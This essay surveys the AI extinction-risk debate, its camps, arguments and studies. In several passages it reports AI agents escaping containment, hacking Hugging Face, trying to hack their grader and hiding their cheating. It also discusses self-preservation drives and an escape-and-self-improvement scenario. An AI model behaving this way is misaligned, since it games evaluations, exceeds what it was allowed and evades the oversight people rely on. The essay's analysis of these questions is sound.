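# How optimists and pessimists argue about AI risk, 2014 to 2026

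## Who are the optimists and pessimists in the AI risk debate?

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Pessimists, whom their opponents often call "doomers", think the chance is high enough to demand major action. Optimists think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or that people can readily prevent it. Participants sometimes state their position as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing such a catastrophe.

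The labels describe only what someone believes about whether AI will cause human extinction. Someone who expects AI companies to do a great deal of damage still counts as an optimist if they do not expect extinction. Some pessimists run AI companies. Dario Amodei left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because he felt it was not taking the dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic, now one of its largest rivals, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026).

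Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of the fear in this debate is about a superintelligence that nobody has managed to align.

### A short chronology

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines much smarter than people could slip out of human control.
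- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial.
- 2023: Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads that institute, organized a second letter, this time for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and thousands of people signed it.
- April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years.
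- April 2025: The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which forecasts a much slower spread through the economy.
- July 2026: Two OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing them, as Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported.
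- Early September 2026: Growing numbers of US lawmakers called for new rules after two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).
- Mid-September 2026: Amodei called for slower development and President Trump called the danger a hoax, as told in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

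### The pessimist argument in five steps

Pessimists disagree about details, but most share an argument, much of which appears in Joe Benton's short post *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote it as he was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

1. *AI will become much more capable than people.* Companies are trying to build systems that can improve themselves, and Benton thinks agents smarter than anyone alive could arrive within a couple of years. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that intelligence is not one quantity which you can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. Any system is good at some problems and bad at others, he says, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

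2. *Those systems may pursue things nobody intended.* Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, said that AI agents had already acted against instructions, escaping containment to cheat on their tasks and altering their answers to hide it. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, regards such problems as technical ones that engineers will solve. That was his line on stage at the 2023 Munk Debate, by the account in *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*.

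3. *People may be unable to contain them.* Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, answers that a murderous AI would have to evade the other AI systems watching it, and keep evading them long enough to make biological weapons or convince governments that they were under nuclear attack. He sees no realistic path to that for at least three years.

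4. *Competition keeps companies from taking enough care.* Benton says the cost of falling behind is too high for any of them to invest properly in safety. Optimists often accept that there is a race and draw the opposite lesson. Decker argues that a company with a comfortable lead can afford to monitor its models and delay when something looks risky, and that if the leaders paused, the laggards would catch up and everybody would have to gamble more. Trump's version is that restraint would hand the lead to China.

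5. *A failure at that level might leave nobody able to correct it.* The roboticist Rodney Brooks has replied that the dangers will not be sudden, so people will see them coming and have time to change course, a point that Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, take up with approval.

The reply to step one has held up worst. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, revisits a 2022 argument about why models at the time could not add one trophy to two. Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", predicted that larger models would manage it, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 managed it, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about fluid flow. These results count against anyone who expected progress to stall in 2022. They do not show where progress will level off, as Alexander grants it will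 somewhere, and they barely affect Pinker's remark about observation and experiment.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to count for either side. It is decent evidence for steps two and three, since the models did something their developer had not asked for and nobody stopped them in time. But it was also a warning that fell well short of catastrophe, roughly as Brooks would have predicted.

The pessimist conclusion depends on all five steps, or something close to them, so an optimist has to reject only one. Different optimists can reject different steps, which is partly why they have so little in common beyond rejecting the conclusion.

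### Three kinds of optimist

Accelerationists want AI sooner. They believe technological advance is inevitable and good for society, and many of them make their fortunes from it. eNCA's list of accelerationists includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, objects to safety rules, arguing that small companies cannot afford them. Andreessen and his allies promote their views by giving a lot of money to political action committees, which donate to lawmakers of both parties. Anthropic is now raising funds to match them.

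Another group, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a broader school which thinks that AI will keep improving without yet replacing everything people do, making it "only" a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet. Buterin puts "only" in scare quotes because a change that large can still do great harm, as it did in the nineteenth century to people outside Europe who faced industrialized opponents without industry of their own. Someone can therefore expect enormous upheaval from AI and still be optimistic that humanity will avoid extinction.

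Critics of the industry think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Schneier and Sanders call them "reformers" and largely side with them. Their examples include Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after she pointed out the risks of ever-larger language models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Many in this group suspect that the extinction story serves the companies' interests. In one version of this view, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang argues that fears of runaway AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. A more practical version is that the heads of the largest companies ask for regulation that would be expensive to comply with and would keep start-ups out.

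Accelerationists say almost the same thing about regulation. They accuse pessimists of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. But Schneier and Sanders want very different remedies from Andreessen. They propose stricter limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project.

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts people into doomers, boosters and "realists" (roughly, the critics), and observes that on nearly every question two of the groups agree against the third. Doomers and realists both think AI poses serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely fast and that realists refuse to see it. At the Munk Debate, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, against LeCun and the computer scientist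 Melanie Mitchell. LeCun stressed how much good AI would do, while Mitchell doubted that it could become so powerful in the near term. Their arguments were hard to reconcile, even though they were on the same team.

The scheme is rough, so it is safer to use it to classify positions than people. A commenter on the post noted that it left out people like Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who call AI very risky but build it as fast as they can. It also left out Bengio, who worries about both extinction and corporate power. The person who replied agreed, and added that Mitchell had since acknowledged in an interview that existential risk was possible, but a lower priority than other things.

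### Should pessimists quit the AI companies?

Pessimists agree about the danger but disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what to do. In the autumn of 2026 their sharpest quarrel was over whether people who fear superintelligence should keep working for the companies trying to build it. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on September 9 over the risk of extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked "the researchers I trained" to leave those companies if safety was their priority.

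Alexander thought this was a mistake and named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), has three parts. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals continue. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment. And a country that adopts this view should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whether or not China does.

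In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues against a walkout by AI company employees who care about alignment. He distinguishes Plan A, working for a global pause, from Plan C, which is everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, it survives because Plan C worked. Plan C depends on the companies being full of people who care about alignment. If all those people left to make Plan A more likely to succeed, they would wreck Plan C, and Alexander doubts that leaving would even help Plan A.

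In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves, put everything into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as the accelerationist's plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, therefore we should get there first. He also objects that a race to superintelligence works equally well for anyone who is ahead, whereas Alexander used to argue for "asymmetric weapons", methods such as logical debate that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong.

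This criticism fairly challenges the assumption that one knows who the good guys are, but it is less fair as a description of what Alexander wants. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, and few accelerationists would support either.

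Mowshowitz argues on ethical grounds that the obvious course for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone is to stop, and that continuing requires a very good reason. He grants that Alexander's point about Plan A failing is strong, but he thinks moderate versions of SURA probably help both plans and that resignations clearly do raise the alarm.

To my eye the most damaging objection is narrower than any of these.

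Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company can announce a conditional pause, move its staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resume training if nobody else follows. Alexander's definition excludes this version because it describes people "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether anyone can align a superintelligence in the middle of a race. If that is hopeless, Plan C can't help and quitting does little harm. If it is only difficult, who still works at the companies matters a great deal. Mowshowitz says he is very uncertain. Decker, an optimist at least about the next three years, takes Alexander's side, so a person's view of the danger is a poor guide to their view on quitting.

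### Four patterns of argument

Optimists and pessimists use the same four kinds of argument against each other. Each has a legitimate form but fails when someone uses it to claim more than it can support.

An appeal to motive answers a claim by pointing to what the speaker gains from making it. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Bengio, a pessimist, makes the charge against his former self. He says he played down the danger for years because he needed to believe his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. Motives matter when an audience has to take somebody's word for something. Decker opens his post by disclosing that a company called Mechanize sponsored it and promising that his views are independent. A reader might reasonably check his claims more carefully because of the sponsorship,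 but it does not make any of them false.

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new case will probably turn out. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, a comparison that puts AI among the technologies that could destroy a civilization. The gradualists whom Buterin describes group AI with the industrial revolution and the internet, which did not destroy civilization. All forecasts depend on comparisons like these, but people go wrong when they choose one because they like the answer it gives.

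The burden of proof is the duty to give evidence, and it determines which side prevails if the evidence falls short. Mowshowitz places it on whoever keeps building AI. Katja Grace (2026) supports placing it there in *Live disagreements with people around me*, where she argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Schneier and Sanders lean the other way. They call existential risks "hypothetical" and the reformers' concerns "well documented", which implies that a danger must be documented before it gets priority. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from the side whose mistake would be worse, but it is a fallacy to treat an opponent's failure to prove a claim as proof that the claim is false.

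Status framing makes a view more or less credible by appealing to the standing of the people who hold it. Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists called for an international regulator in October 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*), and their names were part of the argument. This is legitimate up to a point, because most people cannot check the technical claims and an expert's opinion is some evidence about them. Insults are a cruder form of status framing. eNCA reports that accelerationists describe their opponents as a doomsday "cult". Buterin imagines someone who fears superintelligence asking whether the people racing to build it are "some kind of death cult".

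## What do the two sides disagree about?

Whether any of these patterns is fair in a particular case depends on what the dispute is about. More evidence won't bring optimists and pessimists together if they want different futures, but it might help if they want roughly the same future and disagree about what AI will do. In the second case, calling people cultists wastes everyone's time.

To find out what the two sides disagree about, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews scientists, founders and writers for two or three hours at a time. They covered episodes 1 to 493, except two they could not get.

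DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude separately summarized what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. Every premise had to be a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. At each step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

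Of these, 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, meaning that nobody could consistently believe both. So optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other about existential risk, but they do so much less often about jobs (37% of pairs) and AI's effect on human relationships (26%).

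The models then identified the premises that clashed. Two arguments often clash in several places, and some of those clashes exist only because of others. A *root* disagreement does not depend on any other, and settling it would also remove the disagreements that depend on it. The *baseline* is each premise type's share of all the premises in the two arguments. Forecasts make up 10.7% of premises, so if disagreements were spread randomly across premises, about 10.7% of them would concern forecasts.

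| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Baseline | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | Verification never makes software 100% certain | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
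| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of root disagreements are about what will happen or what causes what. Guests talk about current facts more than anything else, but they clash over them only half as often as the baseline predicts. Current facts still account for nearly one in five root disagreements, so Koçak and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts".

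Values fall below their baseline only among root disagreements. Among all disagreements, they make up 16.1%, close to the baseline of 16.6%. Guests clash over values about as often as expected, but many of those clashes stem from a disagreement about something else. For example, a person who expects AI to kill everyone will judge a delay differently from one who doesn't.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

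*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists the p(doom) of computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero. LeCun told Fridman that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them by building AI step by step. Yampolskiy told him that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two men.

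| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through steadily smarter systems. | AI systems will keep improving, start modifying themselves and meet malicious people. | Forecast | Yes |
| 2. Many groups will build AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Causal | Yes |
| 3. Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Fact | Yes |
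| 4. Engineers can start with a system as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go. | Permanent safety needs hugely complex software with no bugs for a century or more, and nobody has ever managed that. | Causal | Hangs from 1 |
| 5. Designers can build in rules such as "obey humans". | Verification never reaches certainty, especially for a system that modifies itself. | Fact | Hangs from 1 |
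| 6. Making AI better makes it easier to control. | A self-modifying system can hide parts of its code elsewhere. | Causal | Hangs from 1 |
| 7. AI is like the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades. | Safe superintelligence is like perpetual motion. | Causal | Hangs from 1 |

Clashes 2 and 3 rely on the same premise from Yampolskiy, so the three root disagreements are closer to two. The two sides disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for engineers to learn from their mistakes, and whether anyone would survive the first really bad mistake.

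The two sides barely disagree in Clash 1, because AI could improve gradually for decades and still end up rewriting itself. It also isn't obvious that the last four clashes depend on the first. If Yampolskiy conceded that superintelligence would arrive slowly, he would have no reason to give up his point about verification.

The two men are also answering slightly different questions. LeCun says the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of turbojets either, but people still fly. A person could therefore accept much of both arguments and still not know how much certainty is enough when everyone's lives are at stake. The answer depends at least partly on values, and the models recorded no value premise in either argument. Koçak and colleagues note that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but the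 two could still disagree about how small a chance of it is worth taking.

Yampolskiy's argument, as the models extracted it, leaves some of LeCun's premises unanswered. LeCun said that evolution gave social species a desire to dominate, which engineers have little reason to build into a machine. He also said that language models add little to what a search engine already offers somebody trying to make a bioweapon, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail.

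### What the count can miss

Guests left value premises unspoken most often, at 42.5%, compared with 39.7% of definitions and only about 5% of forecasts. The models filled these gaps with whatever premises would make each speaker's argument coherent. This method will probably produce bland premises that both sides would accept, which would hide the kind of disagreement about acceptable risk that LeCun and Yampolskiy may have.

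Koçak and colleagues reply that their method does detect values in other debates. In the debate about AI and human relationships, values account for 29.6% of roots, nearly three times their share on extinction. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes a companion chatbot, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute claims like that, but he thinks human company is better and dislikes seeing AI replace it. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same diagnosis of the extinction debate after months of structured exchanges between opponents. Both points support their case, but the results also depend on the question. People asked whether AI will kill us tend to answer with forecasts, while asking what to do about it brings in their values, as it did when pessimists who agreed about the danger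 quarrelled over whether to quit the AI companies.

The five types also have no place for arguments about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extinction arguments make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than science. On the same podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned to slow AI down, described a specific scenario in which a capable enough system, trained on computers connected to the internet, finds a security hole, moves to machines that people watch less closely, and improves itself there. The models classified the question of whether such arguments are testable under "facts". Koçak and colleagues recognize that the pair is arguing about what counts as evidence, and they list the missing category as a limitation. Some of the disagreements that the table lists under facts and values are therefore probably about the burden of proof.

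The podcast's only host likes technical questions and chooses his guests, which may be why so much of the conversation is about causes and facts. The episodes run from 2018 to 2026, so the models could pair a guest from before ChatGPT with one from 2026 and count a difference due only to when they spoke as a disagreement. What guests were willing to say in public for three hours also may not reflect how they reached their views, and the study makes no claim about their private reasoning.

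Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the comparisons that the percentages come from. In those comparisons, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the clashes on existential risk and agreed on the exact premises for 60%. Differences of fifteen points, like the one for forecasts, are probably real despite this disagreement between the models, but the five-point gap for values is less certain.

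Across all topics, pessimists backed each conclusion with slightly more premises than optimists did, 5.85 against 5.47. The authors guess that pessimists felt they had more explaining to do. Within a topic, both sides used much the same mix of facts, forecasts and values, so the podcast doesn't support the idea that one side reasons from evidence and the other from feeling.

### Artifact or process?

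Koçak and colleagues also grouped the existential-risk arguments by the mechanism they relied on, and found 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. They sum up the contrast as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to treat AI as something people design and can therefore anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to treat it as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee.

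Pessimists most often warned of a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 guests). Optimists most often argued that nobody can see a credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 arguments from 10 guests). The two sides disagree most sharply about motives. Five guests argued that the human urge to dominate came from natural selection and that a designed machine would lack it. Pessimists answer with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, so the urge could appear without anyone designing it.

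The authors matched the two sides' mechanisms by hand, so the contrast is their interpretation, and some arguments don't fit it. Two optimistic guests used unpredictability to support their side, saying that extinction stories assume a simple, predictable path of development that real complex systems don't follow. On the pessimistic side, one argument was that whether an AI tries to preserve itself depends on how people design it.

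*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports a similar contrast, based on 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of newspaper articles and tweets. People argued over whether experts build AI from the top down or whether it emerges from data and computing power, and over whether it is a tool or more like a coworker. But talk of "emergent abilities" appealed most to people who were optimistic about the technology. Critics of the hype preferred "stochastic parrots", a phrase that likens language models to birds repeating words they don't understand. Believing that AI will surprise its makers therefore doesn't make someone a pessimist unless they also think the surprise could be lethal and irreversible.

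### A survey of AI experts

Field surveyed researchers who were more typical than podcast guests. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. With so few responding, people who already cared about the subject may well have been more likely to answer.

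Respondents rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters that closely resemble the artifact and process views. Respondents in the "controllable tool" cluster believed that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster believed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

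These clusters are tendencies, and many people hold views from more than one. Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both.

That position is coherent, especially since "catastrophic" can mean very different things. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction could accept all these estimates.

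Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. That share was 63% for instrumental convergence, while 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.) People who knew the terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

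Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This conclusion is convenient for pessimists, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" statement was 0.23, which means that one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could just as easily lead people to read the literature. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship Field had belonged to, and a handful of people who are both worried and well-read can alone produce a correlation like this. People may also understand an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though most respondents barely knew the name of the theory behind them.

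The framing leans the same way, since Field sorted the objections with a scheme from Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which calls people who doubt the risk "deniers". Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general. Their opinions shifted too little to distinguish from chance, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most worried respondents knew slightly *less* about ordinary machine learning than the others, so an optimist could use Field's argument to explain away the pessimists' worry.

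## Do a speaker's motives show whether a claim is true?

Field attributed skepticism about AI risk to what people had not read. Far more often, each side attributes the other's view to what the other side stands to gain. A motive can make a speaker's word less reliable, but it doesn't refute the speaker's argument. How much less reliable depends on what the speaker would have said anyway.

### What each side says the other wants

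Critics give pessimists four main motives.

- *Hype.* Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic predictions a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". The reasoning, as Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, explains it, is that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to help your business.
- *Regulatory capture.* This is when companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Fortune (2026) sets out Sacks's version, in which Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which gets rid of start-ups and open-source models.
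- *Careers and donor money.* Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores aviation experts and pays "oddball drone bloggers" vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. All the bloggers already think that this is likely.
- *A need for meaning.* Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, writes that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. People who hold that myth can take the danger of AI as proof of their own genius.

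Alexander mentions a fifth, that companies want to distract people from the harm they already do.

People who question optimists' motives mostly point to money. Disconnect, a technology blog, wrote sarcastically that Andreessen "clearly has no ulterior motives" for praising AI, although his praise would also raise the value of AI companies. Huang sells AI chips. LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander points out in an essay that otherwise opposes this kind of argument. Employees who own equity in AI companies also have a financial reason to believe their work is safe.

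A more serious charge is that companies manufacture doubt, as the tobacco industry did from the 1950s after scientists linked smoking to cancer. Seth Baum developed the comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Tobacco companies could delay regulation by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled, without having to prove that smoking was safe. Baum called skepticism "politicized" when people voice it for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. He thought superintelligence was a good candidate for this kind of skepticism, because large corporations might profit from the technology and the science would stay uncertain for a long time.

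Baum found only hints of this at the time. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most were not attacking the scholars they disagreed with. He also took no position on who was right about superintelligence. The comparison with tobacco companies has limits. Independent research proved those companies wrong by showing that smoking causes cancer, but there is no equally conclusive evidence about superintelligence. Several AI executives have also warned that AI might kill everybody, while tobacco executives gave no such warning about cigarettes.

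Critics accuse the same few companies of exaggerating the danger of AI for profit and of hiding it for profit. If a company could profit from either claim, neither side can use its profit motive to decide which one to disbelieve.

### From "Baptists and bootleggers" to "HOAX"

Andreessen (2023) took the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the history of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers liked the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. He argued that in the AI debate, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers exploit the panic to get rules that protect them from competitors. He also wrote that some of the Baptists were "paid to be doomers", and said he would question their motives too, which he would not normally do, because their position was so extreme.

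Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, objected that Andreessen was psychoanalyzing worried people instead of answering them. He had claimed only that AI has no goals and won't want to kill you because it is not alive. His analogy to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition doesn't help him much either, because their profits don't show whether alcohol is harmful.

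Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the charge more bluntly in October 2023. He said some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He thought requiring licenses for AI would crush innovation. Business Insider (2023) read this as an attack on Altman and on Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and reported that LeCun was also lashing out at people who called AI an extinction threat. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released models for anyone to download, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

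The same quarrel reached the White House in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that this time they are real creatures. He also appealed to motive, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

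Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks then accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump. Everyone in the exchange had a stake in it, and they said very little about whether the creatures Clark had described were real.

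The capture charge can at least be checked against a law Anthropic had just backed, California's SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. A company planning to crush start-ups would be unlikely to propose that. No other major AI lab backed the bill, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists two industry groups that opposed it and three more that would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Big technology companies' trade groups would probably have been more supportive if the law favored those companies.

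However, a law can spare start-ups and still favor Anthropic over its large rivals. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about the previous year's bill because its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. He may well be right, but a company that supports regulation when the rules suit it could make the same objection.

In September 2026 Amodei went much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them.

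He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he acknowledged that people had previously accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

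Two days later Trump posted that AI "taking over the World" was "a HOAX", and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, as ABC News reported. The same day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference, and they agreed over the loudspeaker that people were too alarmed. According to Basu, Trump also has a motive, because he has come to think of the AI boom as his own and of the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

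Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but if regulation could ruin companies like Anthropic, that weakens the regulatory capture argument Sacks had been making for a year, that Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it. Both men could be right, since Trump was talking about rules "strongly implemented" and a company might ask for strict rules while expecting weak ones. But then the company would be risking its survival by issuing its warnings, which is a stranger plan than the one Sacks describes.

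Some critics on the left reject both Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and Amodei's solution. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying this but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ten thousand tweets

Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) made much the same accusation against the people attacking the warnings. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing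 that existing liability law could do the job of regulation.

Each kind of attack increased sharply after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral. Much of the activity came from accounts that included those of the White House, Andreessen's venture firm, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and industry-backed political groups such as Leading The Future. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk, but he concludes that the accusation applies equally to the people making it.

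Johnston's method doesn't fully support that conclusion. He searched for hostile posts and then picked out accounts that were pushing the hostile story, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all skeptics have industry ties, or to tell whether the pessimists' accounts would look any different. Criticism would also have jumped after such a big news story even without coordination. Some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, because he founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

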